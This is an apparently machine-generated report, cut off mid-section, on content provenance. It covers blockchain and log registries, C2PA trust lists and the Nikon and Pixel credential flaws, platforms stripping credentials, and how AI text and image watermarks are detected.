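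Neither a public log nor a blockchain ensures that the declarations it holds are accurate. Wüst and Gervais illustrate this problem with supply chains, where an employee or a sensor has to record that goods arrived in a warehouse. If the companies don't trust whoever records the arrival, anyone can enter false data in the blockchain, and if they do trust each other, a shared database is enough. Wüst and Gervais allow that the argument might change if a secure device could connect the record to the physical world. Chips that could reliably report their own workloads would be such a device.

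A blockchain can't ensure that the judgements about AI recorded on it are correct, just as it can't for facts about warehouses. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that many independent auditors, some of them AI models, vote on whether a model's reasoning is sound and record the verdicts on a blockchain, so that nobody needs a central auditor. The system reached 72.4% accuracy, better than the methods it was compared with, but more than a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong.

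### Two blockchains that failed and one that lasted

In 2018, the shipping company Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a permissioned blockchain on which cargo owners, ports, customs offices and competing shipping lines could share documents. Several of Maersk's largest competitors joined. In November 2022, Maersk and IBM announced that they would close it, and it went offline early the next year. They said that the platform worked but wasn't commercially viable because it had never won the cooperation of the whole industry. A blockchain was supposed to suit companies that didn't trust one another, but Maersk and IBM owned this one, and Maersk competed with the shipping lines whose data the platform needed.

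In the same month ASX, which runs Australia's main stock exchange, halted its plan to replace its share settlement system with one based on a blockchain. A review by Accenture had found serious problems with the design, and ASX wrote off about A$250 million before tax. Because brokers already relied on ASX to settle their trades and would have kept doing so, a good database would have been enough by Wüst and Gervais's third question.

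Bitcoin has run since 2009, and Allen and colleagues note that it has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other blockchains have stopped repeatedly. It fits the test well, since its users are strangers who can join at any time and have chosen to do without a bank. It also avoids the warehouse problem, because a bitcoin exists only as an entry on the blockchain and there is no outside fact about who has it that the record could get wrong. Records of training runs, chips and photographs can be wrong, because those things exist outside the record.

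AI rules might one day create a comparable asset, such as a tradeable permit to use a certain amount of computing, which its owner might try to sell twice. Even then, a blockchain wouldn't be the obvious choice, because the EU already runs a market in carbon allowances on a central registry.

### A cheaper log, and who made the entry

In *Aegon*, Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026) extend the case for central logs to the licensing of web content to AI companies. In their design, a broker sells an AI company a licence to read an article, records the sale in an ordinary database and builds a Merkle tree over the entries. Publishers and auditors can then check that a sale is on record and that nobody has altered it since. The three argue that, compared with a blockchain, this offers "the same verifiability without consensus overhead" and runs at the speed of a database. They describe how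 one could measure the overhead, but their argument that it would be lower rests mainly on the success of Certificate Transparency.

The saving is plausible, but "the same" is too strong. The broker holds the signing key and could show a publisher and an AI company different versions of the log, which the two would need to compare roots to detect. The paper lists the broker as a trusted party and acknowledges that an AI company could buy a licence properly and secretly copy the text into its training data by another route. To keep publishers honest about what they delivered, the broker fetches 5% of the licensed pages again and compares hashes. If the broker chose at random, a publisher who cheated on 20 separate sales would have about a 64% chance of having at least one of them checked. These spot checks would work equally well with a paper ledger.

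Moving the record to a blockchain can leave just as much power with the operator. Moore (2026), in *Trustless Provenance Trees*, examines services that register people's creative work on a blockchain for them, including his own, AnchorRegistry. Customers rarely want to hold cryptocurrency or pay blockchain fees, so the service submits every entry from its own account. Readers of the blockchain can see that the service made an entry, but not whether the customer asked for it. An operator could register something in a customer's name without being asked, and a customer could falsely deny requesting a genuine entry.

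Moore's remedy is a secret key that the customer's browser generates and never sends to the service. For each entry, the browser hashes the key together with the entry's identification number, and the service puts that hash on the blockchain. Customers can later reveal the key to prove that an entry is theirs. The scheme doesn't rule out false accusations. Moore claims it does, on the grounds that a customer who can't produce the key must be lying, but an operator could invent a key and use it to register a new work in the name of an innocent person, who would then be unable to produce the key.

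Certificate Transparency avoids the problem because every certificate in a log carries the signature of the authority that issued it, which a log operator can't forge. An AI registry could require the same electronic seal on each company's entry, whether it used a database, a log or a blockchain. Readers would again depend on a certificate authority to tell them whose seal it was, and on whoever runs the search page. AnchorRegistry, for example, can't delete a fraudulent entry from the blockchain, so it hides the entry from its public index, and it could hide a genuine one the same way.

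## How does C2PA decide whose signature counts?

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a picture, video, sound recording or document, so that the file can carry its own record instead of appearing in a registry. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, and the Linux Foundation hosts it. C2PA calls the attached histories Content Credentials. They use ordinary, well-tested cryptography. The harder problem is deciding which signers a viewer should believe, and C2PA keeps a trust list to do this.

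### One picture from camera to viewer

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. Under the C2PA technical specification, the camera writes several statements about the picture, called assertions. One might give the camera model and location, and another might hold a thumbnail. A third contains a hash of the picture, which C2PA calls a "hard binding" because it ties the statements to this one file.

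The camera then lists the assertions in a single document, the claim, and signs it with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the camera embeds in the picture file. The manifest usually adds a few kilobytes.

People may need to verify a photograph decades after the camera's certificate expires. The camera can therefore send a hash to a timestamp authority, a service that signs the hash together with the current time. Someone who checks the picture in 2040 can then see that the camera signed it while its certificate was valid. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*, a white paper by C2PA (2025), notes that a camera without an internet connection can sign first and the timestamp can follow, as long as it arrives before the certificate expires.

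Next, the photographer crops and brightens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The camera's hash no longer matches, so the program writes a second manifest. This manifest lists the original as an "ingredient", records whether the original's credentials passed a check, and lists the crop and the brightening. The program then hashes the edited picture and signs the new manifest with its own key. The camera's manifest stays in the file beside the new one.

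A viewer's program recomputes the hash of the edited picture and checks the editing program's signature, the timestamp and whether the certificate has been revoked. It can check the camera's signature too, but it cannot recompute the camera's hash, because the original picture is no longer in the file. C2PA's *FAQs* state that a viewer without the original can confirm only that an earlier check took place. The viewer therefore has to trust that the editing program checked the original properly and listed every change. If the file still has the camera's signed thumbnail, the viewer can at least compare it with the edited picture by eye.

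With these checks, the viewer doesn't have to trust the e-mail services, news agencies and websites that carried the file, because none of them can alter the picture or its history without breaking a hash or a signature. They can still delete the history, as many platforms do, and the picture then looks like any other picture without credentials.

### Who gets on the list

A forger can follow the same steps with a key they generated themselves and sign a manifest that describes an AI-generated image of a flood as a camera photograph. The hash and signature checks would both pass, but the trust list is supposed to catch the forgery.

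The list names certificate authorities rather than cameras or photographers. The camera's certificate must trace back to a listed authority, and those authorities may issue certificates only to products that C2PA has approved. According to *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025), these certificates have been specific to C2PA since July 2025, so a website's certificate cannot also be used to sign pictures.

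C2PA keeps a separate list for timestamp authorities, which can cheat in a different way. If a thief steals a camera's signing key and the certificate authority revokes the camera's certificate in March, pictures the thief signs in April should fail validation, but a dishonest timestamp authority could date them to February.

C2PA publishes both lists online. At least three certificate authorities have announced that they are on the list for signers: SSL.com in *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025), DigiCert (2025), which described itself as one of the first, and Tauth Labs in KCCR's *Tauth Labs Certified as Issuer of C2PA Content Authentication Credentials*.

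Products qualify through a conformance programme that opened on 4 June 2025. *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, outlines the process. The maker signs a legal agreement with C2PA and documents how the product creates and stores its keys and resists misuse. Programme staff review the documents and ask questions. Once C2PA approves the product, its maker can buy a certificate from a listed authority, which sets its own price.

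Each certificate also states an assurance level, which indicates how confident a viewer can be that the product signed only what it was designed to sign. The higher of the two levels requires stronger protection, typically in hardware. A product may have to provide an attestation from its own chip when it requests a certificate. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level.

Applicants supply most of the evidence. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that companies would at first declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because auditing is complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. In November 2025, Perry and Scouten presented a plan for four levels and independent assessment, tentatively scheduled for the second quarter of 2026. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance*, published in July 2026, calls a product's listing an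 "independent signal" of quality but doesn't mention outside assessors. Until independent assessment begins, a listing mostly shows that a company made detailed promises, that C2PA's staff found them convincing and that C2PA can enforce a contract with the company.

By 14 May 2026 the programme had approved 54 products from 31 companies, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA warns buyers that there is a queue. The programme approved fewer than three companies a month in its first eleven months, and at that pace approving another 120 would take more than three and a half years. C2PA expects the pace to rise sharply, and some of those companies may never apply.

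### The end of the interim list

Before the programme existed, C2PA ran an interim trust list with looser rules. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*, developers could buy a certificate from any authority until the end of 2025 and ask C2PA to add it to the list. C2PA froze the list on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on it still work until they expire, and pictures signed with them before then remain valid under what C2PA calls the legacy trust model.

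The status of an older picture now depends on the viewer's software. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that checking programs may consult the frozen list as well as the official one, but must show users which of the two a signature relied on. They may also ignore the frozen list, in which case a picture that passed in 2025 is now shown as coming from an unknown signer. C2PA's public checking site, Verify, kept using the frozen list.

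### A good signature from someone off the list

C2PA's specification defines three levels for manifests. A manifest is well-formed if it follows the rules of the format. It is valid if, in addition, the signature is correct, nobody has altered the manifest, and the certificate had not expired or been revoked. It is trusted if the signer's certificate also traces back to a list that the checking program accepts.

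An unlisted signer can therefore reach "valid" but no higher status, and what the public sees in that case varies. Under C2PA's July 2026 guidance, a checking tool should report "Valid", meaning that the file is intact but the signer may not be on the list. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a 2025 World Privacy Forum report by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon, describes an older C2PA design guide whose sample display marked the step as "invalid" and called it an "untrusted edit", with the same warning for an unlisted signer as for deliberate tampering. The report also describes an early adopter that shows credentials only if a listed authority backs them, so its users would see no credentials from an unlisted signer.

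If a freelance reporter photographs a protest with a camera that is a listed product, her pictures are trusted whether or not she has a press card or an employer, because the certificate belongs to the camera software and the core standard doesn't identify her. This is an advantage over any system that would license journalists. But if she uses an app from a small human-rights group that has not been through the programme, her pictures get the lower grade, however honest she is. If her camera is an older one, her pictures have no credentials. The World Privacy Forum reports that one camera maker planned to sell the feature as an upgrade only to selected media outlets.

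The burden falls first on toolmakers and affects journalists through the tools available to them. A volunteer developer can download free code that writes correct manifests. DigiCert (2026) warns that correct manifests aren't enough for trusted status and compares conformance to product certification. The developer still has to sign the legal agreement, document the product's security, wait in the queue and pay for a certificate.

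People who already know each other can partly get around this. The specification lets a checking program keep a private "address book" of signers its user has chosen to trust. A picture editor at the newspaper could add the human-rights group's certificate and see its pictures as trusted from then on, but the newspaper's readers would not see them as trusted unless they added the certificate too.

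### Why C2PA vets, and what critics fear

C2PA doesn't accept just any certificate because an ordinary one shows only whose key it is, and a C2PA certificate also has to show that the product holding the key writes truthful manifests. If a forger could buy one for a program that labels every file "taken with a camera", the label would be worthless. The threats that Perry and Scouten list include stolen keys, misuse of a genuine signing program and tampering with the picture before the program signs it. Checking an applicant's name would stop none of these, so somebody has to examine the product.

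Researchers have already obtained credentials for forged pictures. One of the standard's drafters told the World Privacy Forum that most of these cases came from flaws in products rather than in the standard. That answer strengthens the case for inspecting products, but it also implies that a signature is only as reliable as the inspection of the product that made it.

The World Privacy Forum's main complaint about gatekeeping was that, as of July 2025, C2PA had not disclosed how it chose entries for its temporary list or who decided. The Forum did not review the conformance programme, which had only just opened. C2PA has since published the programme's rules, its policy for certificate authorities and its security requirements, which answers much of the complaint. Its public lists still don't show which applicants it refused or which gave up while waiting.

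An 11-member steering committee governed C2PA in September 2025. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the committee in 2024 and TikTok joined in July 2026, according to C2PA's *News*. Several of these companies sell image generators or run the platforms that decide how to display credentials. One of the three leaders of the group that developed the conformance programme is a Google employee, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. This isn't evidence of favouritism, and few other organisations have the expertise. But a small toolmaker who suspects unfair treatment would be appealing to a body led partly by its competitors.

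Nobody keeps a central store of C2PA manifests, and anyone can check a signature, but an industry body decides which signatures count by default, much as browser makers do for website certificates. C2PA is therefore cryptographic but not decentralized, by the definition Allen and colleagues use.

The privacy concerns are about what the manifests contain. A camera can record exactly where and when someone took a picture, which helps a newspaper verify the picture but could also help the police find the photographer. C2PA's own study of possible harms, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, warns that governments could require citizens to sign with state-issued certificates and use them to persecute journalists. An election specialist who had tested the technology told the Forum that metadata could identify a particular phone and its owner.

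C2PA removed named people from the core standard in January 2024, partly to protect photographers at risk. It also asks toolmakers to let users choose what to include, but toolmakers can ignore this advice, and a photographer might not notice. An editor can later redact some assertions, such as the location, but the manifest will show that someone removed a location, and nobody can redact the list of edits.

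Photographers who want credit can add a second, optional signature under rules from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. News organisations sign with their own certificates. Individuals usually have only social media accounts and identity documents, which can't be used to sign, so a company such as Adobe checks those and signs on their behalf. The reader then has to trust that company as well as the camera maker.

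### Other lists, and a public log

The standard allows rival lists. Checking programs must include C2PA's list, but the specification recommends that they let users add others. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, runs a list of verified news publishers that includes Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, Norway's NTB and Ireland's RTÉ. The IPTC also has a demonstration page with files that pass against its own list, another list, both or neither.

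Such lists would spread the power to admit signers. A press-freedom group could vouch for freelancers and small toolmakers whom C2PA has not approved, and it might understand their work better than C2PA does. But a careless list could admit forgers, and someone would still have to decide which lists a phone or website loads. Most people never change such settings, so the default lists would matter most.

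C2PA isn't building trust lists for particular fields. In *Trust lists*, the cryptographer Christian Paquin notes that they fall outside its remit and leaves the choice of list to whoever checks the file. Paquin's draft proposal, *Trust List Information*, suggests that a manifest could link to the list its signer belongs to. A viewer might then learn that a signer unknown to C2PA is on the IPTC's list, instead of seeing only a warning.

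A public log of every certificate, like the ones for websites, would let a phone maker search for certificates that an intruder such as the one at DigiNotar had issued in its name. Outsiders could compare the log with the list of approved products to see whether the authorities were following C2PA's rules. The log would not reveal that a thief had copied the key from a genuine camera, because the certificate would be genuine too.

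The log would also have to protect photographers' privacy. If a device signs every picture with its own certificate, anyone can tell that two anonymous pictures came from the same device. A log with a separate entry for each device might make such tracing easier, so it would have to leave out anything that points to an owner. The log would work only if checking programs rejected unlogged certificates, as Chrome does for websites. C2PA could require this before approving checking programs in its conformance programme.

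C2PA has shown some interest in public logs. Slides that C2PA (2024) presented to the web standards body W3C mention a task force called "Ledgers" and list SCITT, an internet-standards project for logging signed statements, among the extensions to the C2PA standard. But C2PA's news page, which runs to the end of July 2026, has no announcement of a public log of the certificates themselves.

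## What happened when signed pictures went into use?

C2PA's trust list lets a viewer find out which company's product signed a picture, but the viewer still has to assume that the product signs only what it should. That assumption failed within days for Nikon's first C2PA service.

### A camera that signed pictures it had not taken

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new firmware (built-in software) for its Z6III camera. Owners who registered for the new Nikon Authenticity Service could load a certificate onto the camera, which then signed their photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at creators who need people to trust their work.

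A photographer, Adam Horshack, soon found a flaw in the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture. The camera could blend in a stored picture from a different camera and sign the result as its own. Horshack first used a picture from a second Z6III that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that within weeks he had the camera sign an exact copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

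Nikon confirmed the security vulnerability in the Z6 III's C2PA feature on 4 September and suspended the service almost immediately. It told PetaPixel that the feature was technically in beta (*Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, 2025). Later that month, it emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that users' existing pictures also lost their value as proof.

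Nikon's authenticity service does not seem to have returned. It was still off a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III in October 2026, and the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) cover lens support and exposure bugs but not the service.

### Why the false pictures went on passing

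The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already held one could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. A forger could therefore keep the certificate by never connecting the camera.

Revocation should have dealt with those cameras, but it works only if the checking program looks for it. According to PetaPixel, C2PA's free software kit included code for this check, but the available checking tools left it off by default. With the check on, Horshack's forgeries failed. He asked the developers of one tool, c2patool, to change the default. Nikon couldn't make the change itself because other people write and run the tools.

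C2PA's specification lets programs skip checking whether a certificate has been revoked. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis whose authors include a US National Security Agency researcher, C2PA made this check optional to protect privacy. The specification permits only one method, in which the program asks an online service about a particular certificate. This request reveals that somebody at a given internet address is looking at a picture from a given camera. The DigiNotar investigators traced the attack's victims through such requests. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer a method that C2PA forbids, in which each program downloads the whole list of revoked certificates and searches it privately.

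Months after the revocation, the team checked one of the forged Nikon pictures with two tools that C2PA had approved. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

After the DigiNotar breach, a few browser makers could end trust in the company's certificates for most of the web by updating their software. Nobody has similar control over the programs that check pictures. This makes it harder for any one company to suppress a genuine photograph, but it also means nobody can recall a false one everywhere. The German technology site heise, in its *Photo news* commentary, doubted that C2PA had planned for a general recall. It suggested that camera makers check one another's new firmware before release, even if this delays a launch. It also thought the flaw had probably done little damage, because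 few people were using the system yet.

### When a timestamp can save older pictures

Nikon invalidated honest photographers' credentials along with the forgeries. A stolen key does not have to affect so many pictures, because timestamps can separate those signed before the theft from those signed after it.

Suppose a thief copies the signing key from a news agency's camera on 10 March and the agency finds out on 20 March. The certificate authority revokes the certificate, effective 10 March. A picture with a trusted timestamp of 3 March remains valid, because the thief did not have the key that day and an honest timestamp authority will not backdate a timestamp. Pictures stamped after 10 March fail, including the agency's own genuine ones. C2PA presents this as a benefit of timestamps, because they allow a revocation to apply to only some of a key's signatures.

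The revocation has to be dated to the day of the theft. If the authority dated it 20 March, ten days after the theft, forgeries made in between would still count as signed with a good certificate. An agency that doesn't know when the theft happened has to guess. An earlier date invalidates more of its own genuine pictures, while a later one lets in more forgeries.

No cut-off date could separate genuine Z6III pictures from forgeries, because the flaw was in the firmware from the first day. A forgery signed on 28 August could carry the same kind of certificate and timestamp as a genuine photograph signed that afternoon, and both timestamps would be accurate. A cut-off at the launch discarded every signed picture, including genuine ones, but any later cut-off would have left room for forgeries.

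A picture editor could still reason that a photograph stamped on 28 August was probably genuine, because the flaw became public only in September. But a certificate is either revoked or not, so a checking program cannot mark a photograph as probably genuine. The editor would have to use older methods, such as asking the photographer for the raw file and the frames taken just before and after.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found a weakness in the timestamps. The data that the camera signs doesn't refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace it, and the checking tools then show the new date. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so the replacement can only make a picture look newer. That could still help someone pass off a picture of last year's flood as this week's, or discredit a genuine picture by moving its date past a revocation date. The team proposes putting evidence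 of the date inside the signed data.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro had a similar problem with location, which it left outside the protected part of the file. C2PA allows this so that photographers can remove private details later. The researchers changed the location in a signed picture, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

### The Pixel camera, and how to sign closer to the sensor

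In August, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that a compromised Android phone could obtain valid camera credentials for AI-generated images, even though Google's Pixel Camera app held the highest assurance level that C2PA defines. Buchanan had reported the weaknesses at least 90 days earlier. The day the paper was published, YouTube's "captured with a camera" notice disappeared from a demonstration video, and Buchanan presumed Google had removed it by hand. C2PA does not seem to have responded publicly.

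Both cases broke the assumption that a signing device signs only what its own sensor captured. The signatures themselves were sound. Nobody forged one or found two pictures with the same hash, and each certificate belonged to the product it named. The Nikon's software recorded something untrue, although nobody had stolen a key or altered the firmware. On the Android phone, the device's security failed first, and that led to the untrue record.

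A maker can reduce this risk by signing the picture earlier, before other software can substitute something else. In September 2026, Apple announced such a feature, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro. Apple says the phone signs the pixel data at the moment of capture, so that people can verify exactly what the sensor recorded. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed it as something he and colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS had sought for more than a decade. The feature is too new to have much of a security record.

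Even a perfect sensor signature would be valid for a photograph of a screen. Sony's cameras therefore record extra information at the moment of capture, which Sony can use to judge whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image. Photographers can buy a signing licence for $24.99 a year, upload a picture and get a report with a link to share. The service covers still photographs only. The depth check guards against photographs of flat images, but a staged scene with actors has as much depth as a real one, and a true photograph can carry a false caption. A footnote in Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that the service does not check "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

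According to the heise commentary, the screen trick is less dangerous than people often claim. Few editors would believe a photo of the US president published by an unknown person in a small town, even if it were signed. They would much more readily believe a well-known agency photographer standing outside the White House. That is a fair point about newspapers, but on social media a picture can reach many people before an editor looks at it.

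### Most platforms drop the credentials

A signature helps only if it reaches the viewer. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test from October 2025. Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see and that did not mention AI. A test of one video can't show how often platforms remove credentials, but several of the eight are owned by members of C2PA's steering committee.

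Larger audits have counted how often platforms label AI-generated posts. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33%). Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of generators in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms, for a total of 59 uploads because YouTube accepted only the videos. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried signals that software could read.

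| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images only) | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |

The trend looks upward, especially on Instagram, but the two tests used different tools, and the later one used only 17 files, so a single different outcome would move a platform's score by about six percentage points. Results also vary between tests. IPTC reports that in March YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, yet in September it missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

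Ordinary posts fared worse than the test files. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", along with terms about AI, and examined 500 of them by hand. The platforms had labeled only 33% of the realistic fakes the researchers found on subjects such as elections and public security. The median fake had 160,000 views.

When a platform reads a picture's signed history, adds its own label and discards the history, viewers can no longer check the history themselves and have to trust the platform, which C2PA was meant to make unnecessary. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts where the platforms allowed it and found most of the original signals gone, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently attached a signed record of its label to the downloaded file, which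 lets a later viewer at least prove what TikTok concluded.

European law may require AI generators to insert marks that platforms can lawfully remove. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies that offer AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, with four extra months for systems already on sale. Platforms fall under the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent labels as one measure the largest platforms can take against serious risks but does not directly require them.

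Some software now shows credentials to the public. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reports that Android users of Google Messages can hold a finger on a picture and tap "Info" to see how it was made. The app doesn't judge whether the picture is real, and it can't show the history of a file without credentials. Most files still have none, so their absence reveals little about a file.

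### Signers with a reputation to lose

The credentials are easier to interpret when an organisation signs in its own name. One owner's cheating does little harm to a camera model's reputation, but a news agency that signs a fake can lose clients and may dismiss the person responsible. The signature also stops the agency from denying that it published the picture.

Agence France-Presse tested a prototype Nikon camera during the US elections and successfully validated its signed photographs, according to Digital Camera World's *A Nikon prototype camera has helped Agence France-Presse verify photographs*. Nikon then sold the public a camera based on the same idea, but it had a flaw. The agency had no particular reason to look for that flaw in its trial, since its own photographers were not trying to cheat.

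Broadcasters have made less progress. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a Japanese report on an October 2026 conference in Tokyo, found that more of the photographs arriving at broadcasters carry credentials and that staff have begun to use them. Video is harder, and Sony released the first camcorder to support C2PA only in 2025. Adobe's Premiere editing program supports the standard, but the specialised programs that newsrooms use for quick editing do not. The servers and encoders between the editing desk and the viewer must also preserve the credentials, and a single unsupported machine can lose them. The report advises broadcasters to write C2PA support into purchasing contracts and to measure how many credentials reach the viewer intact. It also says that broadcasters now see the system mainly as a way to prove that their own footage is genuine, whereas people once expected it to expose fakes.

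The British government began a trial with a similar purpose in October 2026. Government Communications announced in *Content Credentials* that it would sign some of its digital content over the following weeks, so that journalists, fact-checkers and the public could confirm that it came from an official source. This use suits the technology well, because someone who sees a video of a minister announcing a new tax mainly needs to know whether the government issued it, and a signature can show that.

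Because the trial covers only some content, most genuine government videos will lack credentials, so a fake without them will not stand out. The government also posts on Instagram, where viewers will receive its signed videos without their credentials if Instagram treats them as it treated the researchers' files. Adobe's Inspect, the checking tool that the announcement recommends, accepted the forged Nikon picture when Golaszewski and colleagues tested it earlier in the year.

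Public bodies also need their signatures to last. Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, tried signed pictures before the British government did. One picture passed the usual checks in January 2025, but a year later the unchanged file failed in two of the main tools, which Golaszewski and colleagues attribute partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months. Trusted timestamps are meant to prevent this kind of failure. Google (2025) describes how its Pixel phones create their own timestamps while offline, using a protected clock that the owner can't reset and that runs as long as the phone stays on. Proof of both the picture and its date then depends on the same device.

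## Can a watermark be checked without trusting its owner?

Platforms that strip a picture's signed history usually leave the picture almost unchanged. AI companies therefore also hide a signal, called a watermark, in the pixels, sound or words. A program called a detector can find the watermark even after someone has taken a screenshot of the picture or pasted the text into an e-mail. Most detectors now in use depend on a secret, and whoever holds it decides who can have content checked.

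### Counting green words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one is chosen. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where either "grey" or "overcast" would do. A text watermark leaves its pattern in choices like this one, where the reader doesn't mind which word comes next.

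*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the easiest scheme to calculate with. Before each word is chosen, a program feeds the previous word and a secret key into a function that splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The program then makes the green words slightly more likely. The split looks random and changes with the previous word, so the same word may be green in one sentence and red in the next. Readers don't notice the watermark, but the text contains more green words than chance would produce.

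The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It repeats the split for each word and counts the green ones. Suppose it finds 130 green words in a passage of 200. A writer who doesn't know the key would pick a green word about half the time, so an unmarked passage should have about 100. The count varies between passages with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7 words. Dividing the surplus by this figure gives a score called z:

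z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

An unmarked passage would contain at least 130 green words by luck about once in 90,000 times, so a count that high is strong evidence that a single suspicious passage is watermarked. But a website that tested ten million unmarked texts would flag about 110 by accident. Requiring 140 green words would reduce the expected false alarms to less than one, but the website would then miss marked texts with 130 to 139.

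Short passages give weaker evidence. If 65 of 100 words are green, the same proportion, z is only 3, and chance alone produces that about once in 740 passages. Editing also weakens the evidence. A word's colour depends on the word before it, so if someone replaces a random quarter of the 200 words, only about 56% of the neighbouring pairs survive (0.75 × 0.75). The surplus of green words falls from 30 to about 17, and the probability of getting such a surplus by chance rises from 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 120.

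OpenAI's tests of its own text watermark, textGrain, show both effects. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those twice as long. After a quarter of the words had been changed, it found the mark in only 17%. Detection rates for mathematical text were substantially lower even before any editing, because such text leaves the model less choice of words.

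Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The key and the last few words determine the random number that settles each word choice, whereas other watermarks favour a set of green words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards. The method still needs real choices between words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, and most computer code is similarly constrained.

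### Marks in pictures and sound

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph does, because millions of pixels can each change slightly without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind's SynthID for images uses one neural network to make these changes and another to recognise them. The mark is meant to survive screenshots, resizing and compression, any of which can destroy C2PA metadata. But it carries much less information than a signed history, and an outsider can't calculate the chance of a false alarm from a simple count. On its help page, OpenAI says only that errors are "rare".

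OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images on 19 May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* calls this the first time a major Google rival had built in the technology. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records that audio followed on 31 July and that the company expanded its provenance work to text in the EU on 5 October. Anyone can upload an image or audio file to OpenAI's checking tool, but it recognises only OpenAI's content. A result of no signal is inconclusive, since the mark may have worn off or the file may come from another company's model.

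### The keyholder as registrar

A secret-key detector works like a registry, although it keeps no list of marked texts. Only the keyholder can check whether a text is marked, so users depend on the keyholder to give them access and to answer truthfully.

Access to watermark checks is most restricted for text. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, only approved organisations, including research and academic institutions, can check text, and OpenAI reviews each application. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and educational bodies. A university could therefore apply to check a student's essay for Claude's mark, but the student doesn't belong to any of the listed groups.

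Users also have to trust the detector's operator to report the result honestly. Suppose a newspaper receives a forged memo that embarrasses an AI company and asks the company whether its model wrote it. A reply of "no watermark found" could mean that the memo never had a watermark, that editing destroyed it, or that the company found one and concealed it. The newspaper could test the detector on a thousand passages written by the model and a thousand written by people years ago. This would measure the detector's usual accuracy, but it would not reveal whether the company lied about this memo.

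A zero-knowledge proof could let outsiders verify the company's answer without seeing its key. The company would publish a hash of the key once. With each answer, it would supply a proof that it ran the agreed detection procedure on the text using the key that matches the hash. Outsiders could check that the model actually uses this key by having it write new text and asking for proofs about that text. The company would still decide whose questions to answer.

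### One detector for several companies

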